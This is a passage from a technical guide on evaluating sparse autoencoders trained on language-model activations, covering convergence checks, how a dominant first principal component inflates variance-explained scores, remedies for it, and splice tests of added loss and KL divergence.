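In the steep part of the curve, differences between runs mostly reflect optimisation settings. Gao and colleagues found that batch size and gradient clipping substantially affected error at a fixed compute budget but had little effect on error at convergence. The best learning rate for a fixed budget was about four times the best one for convergence. A run with lower error early in training may therefore have higher error at convergence.

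A fair comparison of two designs needs the same L0, the same evaluation tokens, a tuned learning rate for each, and a bias and norm ratio that have settled in both runs. Two SAEs with the same number of latents can then be compared after the same number of training tokens, if the gap between them has stopped changing. SAEs of different widths are harder to compare, because the wider one is further from convergence after the same number of tokens. The site also matters, since earlier layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens.

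Some codebases evaluate a running average of the SAE's weights, as Gao and colleagues do, rather than the current weights. The averaged SAE is generally worse early in training, so early scores from averaged weights are not comparable with those from current weights.

### Undertraining, a bad learning rate or a floor

Three scores, each taken at double the previous token count, give a first estimate of how much improvement remains. The estimate assumes that the learning rate is constant and that the error above the floor falls as a power of the number of tokens. The improvement from each doubling is then a fixed fraction of the one before. For example, if the FVU is 0.260 after 100 million tokens, 0.230 after 200 million and 0.212 after 400 million, the improvements are 0.030 and 0.018, a ratio of 0.6. All future doublings together would lower the FVU by another $0.018 \times 0.6/(1 - 0.6)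 = 0.027$, so the estimated floor is 0.185 and the run is still undertrained. If the two improvements are about equal, there is no sign of a floor yet.

The estimate is sensitive to noise and assumes that the curve keeps its shape, so it is worth checking with two short branches from a checkpoint, one unchanged and one with a quarter of the learning rate. If many latents are dead, a fresh run with a centred bias and an auxiliary loss is also useful.

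| Behaviour of the run | Result of the check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| FVU falls with every doubling of tokens | The unchanged branch keeps improving | Undertraining |
| FVU is flat or jumps around | FVU drops soon after the learning rate is cut | Learning rate too high |
| FVU falls smoothly but very slowly | A fresh run at a higher rate reaches the same FVU with fewer tokens and no extra dead latents | Learning rate too low |
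| FVU is flat and many latents are dead | The fresh run with the remedies scores lower | Unused dictionary |
| FVU is flat and most latents are live | Neither branch helps, but more latents or a higher $k$ does | Floor for this $n$ and $k$ |

The learning-rate rows are based on how gradient descent behaves in general, and the SAE evidence for them is mixed. Gao and colleagues tried several schedules that lower the rate over time and found that they didn't consistently reduce the number of tokens needed to converge. Anecdotally, they noticed fewer dead latents when they lowered the rate late in a run. They also found that the largest usable rate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so it should be about four times smaller for 65,536 latents than for 4,096.

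## Checking whether one direction dominates the score

A converged SAE with few dead latents can still have a low FVU just because it reconstructs one direction well. In the middle layers of many language models, the first principal component (PC1) holds more than 90% of the activation variance, so an SAE that reconstructs PC1 well gets a low FVU even if it reconstructs everything else badly. PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, and the content FVU together show whether this is happening. The content FVU is the FVU after removing PC1 from both the activations and the errors.

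### Massive activations

The dominant direction usually comes from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short text are massive. They always lie in the same two dimensions and occur only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occur only on the first token.

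Massive activations appear abruptly after one early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one feed-forward layer, whose output becomes massive when a single coordinate of its input passes a threshold. The affected tokens receive most of the attention in later layers but contribute almost nothing to the attention output, so a head that attends to them leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged.

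A short calculation gives the effect on variance. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the tokens carries the same extra vector, of length $A$, and let $V$ be the total variance of everything else. The extra vector adds a variance of $p(1-p)A^2$ along its own direction, so

$$w_1 \approx \frac{p(1-p)A^2}{p(1-p)A^2 + V}.$$

In one evaluation of GPT-2, 1.4% of the tokens had extreme norms. If their extra vector is 47 times as long as the typical deviation $\sqrt{V}$ of the other tokens, $w_1$ is 97%, which matches the measured value. Centring doesn't remove the variance these tokens add, because the mean contains only 1.4% of the extra vector.

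Under the formula, $w_1$ also depends on text length. If only the first token is extreme and each text has 2,048 tokens, $p$ falls to 0.05% and $w_1$ falls to 52%, even though the host and the SAE are unchanged.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a related bound for uncentred activations. They also tested the cause by deleting the first layer's MLP output on the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and the entropy of the activations' spread across directions stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

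The high effective ranks of GPT-2 and the Pythia models in the previous section don't rule out this kind of dominance, because Simon and colleagues computed them after LayerNorm, where 1% of the tokens can no longer hold most of the variance. The check therefore has to use the same activations as the FVU, which are usually the raw ones.

### Splitting the FVU in two

Let $v$ be the unit vector along PC1. Each error $e_i$ is the sum of a part along $v$ and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to $\lVert e_i \rVert^2$. The same holds for the deviations $x_i - \mu$. Summing over tokens and dividing by the total squared distance from the mean gives

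$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

Here $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ compares the errors along PC1 with the variance along PC1, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ does the same for all the other directions. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term vanishes and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w_1}.$$

For example, the toy SAE from the first section has a total FVU of 0.02, and its host has $w_1 = 0.9$. The table gives the squared errors and distances separately for each of the two directions.

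| | Along PC1 | Perpendicular to PC1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.093 | 0.707 | 0.80 |
| Squared distance from the mean | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| FVU | 0.003 | 0.177 | 0.02 |

The SAE explains 98% of the total variance but only 82% of the content variance. The approximate rule gives a content FVU of 0.02/0.1 = 0.20, which is 13% too high because 12% of the squared error lies along PC1. If a share $s$ of the error lies along PC1, the content FVU is exactly $(1-s)$ times the rule's value. The rule therefore gives an upper bound on the content FVU, which is tight when $s$ is small.

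The split also gives a better baseline than always predicting the mean. An output that reproduces PC1 exactly and nothing else has a total FVU of $1 - w_1$. At a site where $w_1$ is 97%, this baseline explains 97% of the variance with one number per token.

### Results on ten host models

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten hosts: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. They collected activations from the residual stream after the middle layer, using 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut off each entry at 128 tokens. The SAEs used TopK with $k = 64$ and $n = 4d$, with five random seeds for most hosts. Training took 20,000 steps of Adam with batches of 4,096, so each activation was used about 16 times.

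The table gives their results on 200,000 test tokens for nine of the hosts. The last column is for SAEs trained with PC1 removed, a remedy described below.

| Host | $w_1$ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio | Content FVU, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 | 0.112 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 | 0.147 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 | 0.137 |
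| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 | 0.223 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 | 0.243 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 | 0.218 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 | 0.215 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the best total FVU and the worst content FVU. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the content variance unexplained. The baseline that reproduces only PC1 would already explain 99.89% of the total variance.

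On all nine hosts, less than 0.3% of the error lay along PC1, and the approximate rule was accurate to within 0.2%. Anyone who knows $w_1$ can therefore convert the total score of an SAE like these without rerunning it.

The content scores show that the SAEs learned more than PC1. On GPT-2, the SAE left 14% of the content variance unexplained. PCA left 54% with 64 further principal components, and 36% when it could choose the best 64 components separately for each token. The scores can't be used to rank the SAEs by quality, because the host models differ in $d$ and $n$. A later section compares the Pythia models by size.

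Vision models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, an image model, PC1 held 96% of the variance, and the SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.34. A version of DINOv2 trained with registers, which are extra tokens that take over the role of the extreme ones, had a $w_1$ of only 4%. Its total FVU was 0.43, about 33 times as high as the ordinary model's, but its content FVU was 0.44, less than a third higher.

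### Public SAEs

Delisle and Tan also scored SAEs that other groups had released. Total and content FVU differed little for Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2), Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B) and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, with median ratios of 1.02 to 1.05. These figures depend on how extreme tokens are treated. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, Delisle and Tan excluded the start and end markers. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each token's activations to the same length, and Delisle and Tan scored them on those rescaled activations. When they mapped the output of one GPT-2 SAE back to the original activations, its ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9.

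Even a collection with a small median ratio can have an affected layer. The ratio for Gemma Scope was 1.56 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. The median ratio for Gemma Scope 2 was 2.1, again without the start marker. One of its SAEs, for layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, had a total FVU of 0.124 and a content FVU of 0.274.

Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, gave the most extreme results because its developers had removed tokens with extreme norms from the training data. The table shows the scores of two of these SAEs for Qwen3-8B-Base, both with $k = 50$, first on all tokens and then without the 0.8% whose norm was more than ten times the median.

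| Layer | Tokens | $w_1$ | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | 99.7% | 1.02 | 178 |
| 7 | Ordinary | 2.9% | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| 18 | All | 99.1% | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| 18 | Ordinary | 2.5% | 0.329 | 0.337 |

In layer 18, including the extreme tokens improves the total score, even though the SAE reconstructs them very badly. It reproduces enough of their length along PC1 to explain most of the total variance, and its large errors in other directions are small by comparison.

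The approximate rule is less accurate here. In layer 7, it gives a content FVU of about 350, twice the true value, because about half of the error lies along PC1. An SAE that was never trained on extreme tokens can't be expected to reconstruct PC1 accurately, so its content FVU has to be measured directly.

Text length affects the total FVU of real SAEs too, as the formula for $w_1$ predicts. On a public SAE for Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured a total FVU of 0.024 on 128-token texts and 0.119 on 2,049-token ones. The content FVU fell from 0.194 to 0.178, so the SAE is slightly better on long texts, even though the total FVU makes it look five times worse.

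### Many sets of latents can reconstruct PC1

PC1 is a well-defined direction, but an SAE can reconstruct it in infinitely many ways. One latent whose decoder direction is $v$ is enough. Two latents also work if they lean away from $v$ by the same angle $\theta$ on opposite sides:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. To reconstruct $a v$ with $a > 0$, each latent takes the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, and the parts along $u$ cancel.

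For example, let $\theta$ be 60 degrees and $a$ be 10. The two directions are $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(0.5, -0.87, 0)$, each latent has the value 10, and the sum is $(10, 0, 0)$. A second SAE could use $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, 0, -0.87)$ and be just as accurate. The cosine similarity between a latent of the first SAE and a latent of the second is only 0.25.

Nothing in TopK training favours one of these solutions over another as long as they fit within $k$, so which one a run reaches depends on its random initialisation. In each of the ten hosts, Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents partly aligned with PC1, about 1% of the live ones. At most 2.6% of these were shared between two training runs, meaning that the other run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to them.

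They then ranked latents by importance, which is how much the host's prediction loss rises when a latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, only 4 to 13% of the 50 most important latents were shared, compared with 47 to 63% of all live latents. One would normally expect the important latents to be the most reproducible.

The cancellation between latents explains most of this result. If one of the two latents in the example is set to zero, the output becomes $(5, \pm 8.7, 0)$. The squared error is 100, the same as when both latents are removed, and three quarters of it lies outside PC1. Delisle and Tan tested this on the 50 most important latents by removing only the part of each contribution that lies outside PC1. This raised the loss by 88 to 100% as much as removing the whole contribution in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but only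 71% as much in Llama-3.1-8B. A latent can therefore rank as important because removing it leaves part of other latents' contributions uncancelled, even if it represents nothing in particular.

Two results limit the claim. The low agreement depends partly on how one measures importance. Excluding the loss on the first position from GPT-2's importance ranking raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. PC1 also accounts for little of the disagreement between whole dictionaries, because 44% to 68% of all live latents were shared whether or not PC1 had been removed.

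### Comparing the remedies

Reporting the content FVU is enough to correct the score. Whether to change the SAE as well is a separate decision, and the possible changes improve different things.

**Removing PC1 before training** takes three steps:

1. Find the mean and PC1 on a sample of training activations.
2. Subtract both the mean and the part along PC1 from every activation, and train the SAE on what remains.
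3. Add the mean and the original part along PC1 back to the output.

In the hosts where important latents had been less reproducible than average, this raised the shared fraction of the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5%. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but only by 1 to 5% elsewhere. The difference comes from how many latents had been used for PC1. In GPT-2's standard SAE, 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with extreme norms had directions that lean towards PC1, but only 3 did on ordinary tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 27 did on ordinary tokens.

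This remedy has a slight advantage in the comparison, because it uses the part along PC1 as a 65th number for each token. With $k$ reduced to 63 to offset this, the SAEs kept 68 to 80% of the improvement in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and over 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The remedy also leaves PC1 outside the dictionary, so no latent accounts for it.

For an existing SAE, an alternative that takes less work is to leave out every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01, though this repairs only the importance ranking. Doing so excluded at most 4% of the live latents and gave shared fractions of 77.5 to 96%.

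A magnitude penalty adds $\beta \sum_j z_j$ to the TopK loss. Two latents on opposite sides of $v$, each at an angle $\theta$ to it, need a total activation of $a/\cos\theta$ to reconstruct $a v$, while a latent along $v$ needs only $a$, so the penalty favours the single aligned latent. On GPT-2, setting $\beta = 0.3$ raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 6% to 95%, while L0 and content FVU stayed almost the same.

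The penalty's strength is hard to choose in advance. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also clipped the gradients, $\beta = 0.3$ silenced almost every latent and gave a content FVU of 1.00. On Pythia-1.4B, $\beta = 0.1$ worked well, but $\beta = 10$ reduced L0 to 8 and more than doubled the content FVU. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty already have this preference, and they shared at least 95% of their top 50 in every host tested. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem as TopK in the strongly affected hosts.

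**Starting one latent along PC1** requires changing only the initial weights. On GPT-2, it reduced the median number of partly aligned latents from 65 to 1 and raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 5.5% to 68%. However, it is the least attractive of the three because content FVU rose by 11% and the number of live latents fell by a quarter.

Normalising each token divides every centred activation by its length. This barely changed the content FVU on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. A variant that also subtracts the average across coordinates made the content FVU 47% worse on Qwen-2.5-7B. A score computed on the normalised activations is less dominated by PC1, but the SAE's output in the original space is no more accurate.

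**Dropping extreme tokens from training** produces an SAE specialised in ordinary text. On ordinary tokens, content FVU improved by about 1% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, roughly as much as when PC1 was removed, but worsened by 23% in Qwen-2.5-7B. On all tokens, the GPT-2 SAE had a total FVU of 3.5. Such an SAE can be used inside the host model only if the extreme tokens keep their original activations.

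The table compares the remedies on GPT-2. Each change is relative to the standard SAE in the same experiment, where 5 to 6% of the top 50 were shared.

| Remedy | Change in content FVU | Top 50 shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove PC1 before training | −2% | 73% | One extra number per token, outside the dictionary |
| Magnitude penalty, $\beta = 0.3$ | −0.5% | 95% | Strength needs tuning |
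| One latent started along PC1 | +11% | 68% | Fewer live latents |
| Rescale each token to length 1 | +1% | – | Length of every token needed |
| Drop extreme tokens from training | −1.5% on ordinary tokens | – | Fails on the dropped tokens |

Removing PC1 is the best choice when $w_1$ is very close to 1, as in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the other host models, reconstruction improves only slightly, and the main reason to retrain is to get important latents that recur between runs. Whitening, discussed in the previous section, lowered Qwen's content FVU by 39% but raised its total FVU to 2.4 times the standard value, so anyone judging by total FVU alone would have rejected it.

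### Dropping the first token

Excluding the first position from the evaluation is simpler than any of these remedies, but it works only in some hosts. The table gives $w_1$ before and after the exclusion, with PC1 recomputed each time.

| Host | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
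| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the first token carries nearly all of the dominant variance, so dropping it stops one direction from dominating the score. In the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, other tokens carry enough of that variance to keep $w_1$ high even without the first token. Gemma-2-2B requires excluding all special tokens, which lowers $w_1$ to 15%.

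Llama went from 3% to 91% when the text was tokenised without its start marker, so before an exclusion rule is reused, it has to be checked on the exact inputs used for the evaluation.

### Hosts and layers with less dominance

The Gemma-2 models are less affected than the others. Different seeds shared 87% and 92% of the 50 most important latents, compared with 58% of all live latents. The models' total scores are still misleading on text that includes the start marker, because the content FVU was 3.3 to 4.5 times the total. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't remove the need to measure $w_1$.

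PC1's share of the variance also differs between layers of the same host. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% in layer 12 but 11% in layer 23, the last. In layer 23, 96% of the top 50 latents were already shared, and removing PC1 brought no improvement. With a $w_1$ of 11%, the content FVU can be at most 1.12 times the total FVU. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share rose from 10% after the first layer to 93% after the fourth, then fell to 45% after the eleventh. In untrained copies of the same model, it stayed between 4% and 5% at every layer.

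The dominance therefore comes from training the host, and it starts early. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B. A study that compares SAEs across checkpoints of a host should compute $w_1$ at each one, because a sudden drop in total FVU may only be due to massive activations appearing.

### Is reconstructing PC1 real work?

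One objection to the content FVU is that it discards something the host model needs. Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, and the model's predictions collapsed. Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 part of every activation with its average, which raised the prediction loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats per token in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. An SAE that failed to reconstruct PC1 would do similar damage, so reconstructing it is necessary.

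The dominant direction is easy to reconstruct because it takes only one number per token, and that number often hardly depends on the text. Setting LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to their average values did no measurable harm. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, giving each position its own average PC1 value restored the loss to within 0.01 nats of normal. This wasn't enough in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the loss was still 4.44, or in Pythia-6.9B, so the value on individual tokens matters more in those models.

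PC1 also carries little information about meaning. On four text classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment, classifiers given only PC1 averaged 38 to 40% accuracy, compared with 79 to 86% for those given the whole activation. Removing PC1 from the activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

I think the objection justifies reporting both scores, but not relying on the total. The total FVU mostly measures a task that a single latent could do, so it is a poor measure of the thousands of other latents. But the content FVU ignores errors along PC1 that could ruin the host's predictions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an error of 1% of the variance along PC1 would be nine times the entire content variance.

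### Computing and reporting both scores

The calculation needs one pass over a sample of activations to find PC1 and one over the evaluation tokens:

1. Save the activations in a format with enough range. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that Gemma 3's exceed 65,536, the limit of the float16 format, and become infinite there.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix on a sample of training tokens in double precision, and take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as $v$. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 activations.
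3. For each evaluation token, compute the deviation $y_i = x_i - \mu$, using the same $\mu$ as in the total FVU, and the error $e_i$. Their parts along PC1 are $a_i = v \cdot y_i$ and $b_i = v \cdot e_i$.
4. Add up $a_i^2$, $b_i^2$, $\lVert y_i - a_i v \rVert^2$ and $\lVert e_i - b_i v \rVert^2$ over all tokens, and call the sums $A_1$, $B_1$, $A_c$ and $B_c$.

Then

$$w_1 = \frac{A_1}{A_1 + A_c}, \qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{B_1 + B_c}{A_1 + A_c}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{B_c}{A_c}.$$

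Step 4 subtracts the PC1 part from each vector before squaring. Subtracting $A_1$ from the total instead would lose precision when $w_1$ is close to 1.

The same calculation should be repeated without the first position and the special tokens. If $w_1$ then drops to a few per cent, the scores on the remaining tokens are a good summary of ordinary text. The second component is also worth checking. In Pythia-160M it held less than 1% of the variance in the middle layers, and removing PC1 alone raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 4% to 86%. Removing more components helped little or not at all. If several components dominate, as in the genomic model Evo1, the same split works with their combined share in place of $w_1$, but the number removed has to be reported.

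A complete entry for the Qwen SAEs would list the middle layer, an L0 of 64, 128-token texts with the first token included, $w_1$ of 99.9%, total FVU of 0.0004 and content FVU of 0.33. When a paper gives only the total, a reader with access to the host model can put an upper bound on the content FVU by measuring $w_1$ on similar text. For example, if a paper reports 99% variance explained at a site where $w_1$ is 95%, the content FVU is at most 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

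## Measuring what reconstruction error does to the host model

The splice test replaces the host model's real activation with the SAE's output and measures how much worse the host then predicts text. Total and content FVU measure only distances between activations.

### The splice test

The test compares two runs of the host on the same held-out tokens:

1. Run the host normally. At every position, store the probability $p_v$ that it gives to each possible next token $v$, and the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next.
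2. Run the host again up to the SAE's site, and continue with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at every position.
3. Store the new probabilities $q_v$ and the new loss.
4. Average two quantities over tokens: the rise in loss, called the added loss, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v p_v \ln(p_v/q_v)$.

Both results are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and are zero for a perfect reconstruction. An SAE trained on normalised activations has to map its output back to the original space before it is spliced into the host model.

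The added loss depends only on the probabilities given to the token that came next, while the KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens. Suppose the host gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the splice changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token comes next. The added loss is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42. The two measures also differ on average, because real hosts' predictions have systematic errors. The averages would be equal if the host's probabilities matched the true frequencies of next tokens.

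The added loss can be negative, unlike the KL divergence. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports negative added loss on masked tokens in shallow layers of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report an added loss of −0.20 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with $k = 64$, compared with +0.10 for an ordinary TopK SAE. For each token, their method splices at the layer whose activation contributes most to the probability of the true next token. They attribute the gain to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. As they point out, the spliced activation depends only on earlier text. But the choice of layer depends on the true next token, so the host couldn't reach this loss on text whose next token is unknown. A negative added loss also means that the SAE has changed the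 host's predictions, so it is not better than the zero added loss of a perfect reconstruction.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three protocols for splicing in transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that predict an MLP block's output from its input. Two of them replace several MLPs at once. In the clean-input protocol, every transcoder receives activations from the normal run, while in the error-propagating protocol, each one receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier replacements. The single-layer protocol replaces one MLP at a time. The three protocols would give similar results if every replacement were faithful, so a large gap between their results is a sign of error.

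### Loss recovered and its baselines

An added loss of 0.1 nats is hard to judge in isolation. Many papers therefore compare it with the damage from an ablation, which replaces the activation with a constant. With $L$ for the average loss,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Karvonen and colleagues define it with zero ablation, where the constant is a vector of zeros. Ognev and colleagues use mean ablation, where the constant is the mean activation. Suppose the clean loss is 2, the spliced loss 3, the zero-ablation loss 5 and the mean-ablation loss 4. The same SAE then has these scores:

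| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss | 3 − 2 | 1 nat |
| Added loss relative to the clean loss | (3 − 2)/2 | 0.5 |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) | 0.67 |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) | 0.5 |

An SAE scores higher when the baseline is more damaging. If zero ablation gave a loss of 12 instead of 5, the same SAE would recover 90%. A loss that high is plausible when ablating a residual stream, because a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens already has a loss of 10.8.

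Zero ablation also gives an SAE credit for reproducing the mean activation, as the uncentred FVU does. In the example, an SAE that always outputs the mean has a spliced loss of 4, so it recovers 33% of the loss under zero ablation and 0% under mean ablation.

Loss recovered is a poor way to compare sites because the baseline also depends on the site. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the host has computed so far, while zeroing one MLP output leaves the rest of the stream intact. If zeroing adds 10 nats to the loss at the residual stream and 0.2 at the MLP output, an SAE that adds 0.1 nats recovers 99% at the residual stream and 50% at the MLP output.

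Gao and colleagues propose instead converting the spliced loss into the pretraining compute a language model would need to reach it. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss under zero ablation, but the spliced model's loss was what a language model would reach with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A rough calculation shows that these two figures are compatible. If the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, the clean loss is 2 nats, and zero ablation adds 10 nats, the missing 1.8% is 0.18 nats. The equivalent compute is then $(2/2.18)^{20}$, or 18% of the original. Under the same assumptions, the SAE in the table, which has a spliced loss of 3 nats, reduces the equivalent compute to 0.03% of the original.

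Each form has its uses:

- **Added loss** needs no baseline and is the simplest way to compare SAEs on one host and one set of tokens.
- **Zero ablation** needs no activation statistics and allows comparison with many older papers. At an MLP or attention output, it also has a clear meaning, since the block then contributes nothing.
- **Mean ablation** matches the FVU, because both compare the SAE with a constant output at the mean.
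- **Equivalent compute** expresses the damage in terms of the host's capability, but it requires a known relation between loss and compute for similar models.

Mean ablation is the better default of the two baselines, but it can also be very damaging, especially in a host like Qwen-2.5-7B, where replacing PC1 alone with its mean ruins the predictions. An SAE that reproduced little besides PC1 could therefore recover much of the loss in that model. Reporting the clean, spliced and mean-ablation losses and the KL divergence, instead of a single ratio, lets readers see how much the baseline contributes to the score.

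*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "added loss" for the version relative to the clean loss. In AI Safety Foundation's *Reconstruction score metric*, the documentation of an SAE library, the formula averages the recovered fraction over items, but the code sums the losses first and divides once. The two agree in the documentation's example because all its items have the same losses, but they can differ on real text, for the same reason that per-token and pooled FVU do.

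### Why FVU and added loss can disagree

The FVU weights squared error equally in every direction, so an SAE can lower it most by reconstructing the directions with the most variance. The host model's loss depends instead on how sensitive later layers are to each direction.

Suppose the activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another. Each unit of squared error adds 0.01 nats along the first and 0.5 nats along the second. One SAE reconstructs the first direction exactly and drops the second. Another reconstructs the second exactly but has a mean squared error of 10 along the first.

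| SAE | FVU | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the low-variance direction | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate along the high-variance direction | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The first SAE has a tenth of the second one's FVU but adds five times as much loss.

Ognev and colleagues' results show a reversal of this kind between a crosscoder and USAE, an earlier method for sharing one dictionary among several models. The table gives the scores for two of their four host models. Loss recovered is measured against mean ablation.

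| Host | Method | Variance explained | Loss recovered | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.942 | 0.477 |
| Qwen3 | USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2 | Crosscoder | 0.690 | 0.919 | 0.570 |
| Llama-3.2 | USAE | 0.743 | 0.885 | 0.712 |

On two of the hosts, the crosscoder explains less variance than USAE but preserves predictions better. On the other two, USAE is better on all three measures.

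Within one SAE design, reconstruction error and added loss in the host model usually rise and fall together. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and both added loss and KL divergence when they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents. But TopK SAEs added less loss than other designs at equal squared error. The FVU is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing an SAE's width, but comparing designs also requires the splice test.

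### First-order and second-order effects

A Taylor expansion makes the role of sensitivity exact. Let $\ell(x)$ be the host's loss as a function of one token's activation, $g$ its gradient and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. With the error $e = x - \hat{x}$,

$$\ell(\hat{x}) - \ell(x) \approx -\,g \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} H e.$$

The first-order term depends on the angle between the error and the gradient $g$, so an error at right angles to $g$ has no first-order effect, however long it is. Olmo and colleagues tested this with random perturbations of activations in GPT-2. The length of a perturbation correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the effects of perturbations of the same size could differ by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction. The first-order term generally predicted the change in loss much better than length did, especially for small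 perturbations and in later layers.

The first-order term is less useful for an average over many tokens. The gradient depends on which token comes next, but the SAE's error depends only on the activation. If the host's probabilities are right on average, the gradients for the possible next tokens cancel, and so do the first-order effects, leaving the second-order term even when the errors are small.

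For the KL divergence, the first-order term is always zero, because the divergence has its minimum at $e = 0$. The leading term is

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e, \qquad F = J^{\top}\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big) J,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the host's logits (its outputs before they become probabilities) with respect to the activation. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the predictions change in each direction. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) treats it as the natural measure of distance between activations, and notes that minimising ordinary squared error need not preserve these distances.

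While this approximation holds, halving every error vector cuts both the FVU and the KL divergence to a quarter. The approximation fails for large errors. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) gradually lengthened perturbations in layer 6 of GPT-2 small and found that the KL divergence stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. Measurements with small perturbations can therefore mislead about the effect of a larger reconstruction error, which has to be measured with the full splice.

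### Whether SAE errors are worse than random errors

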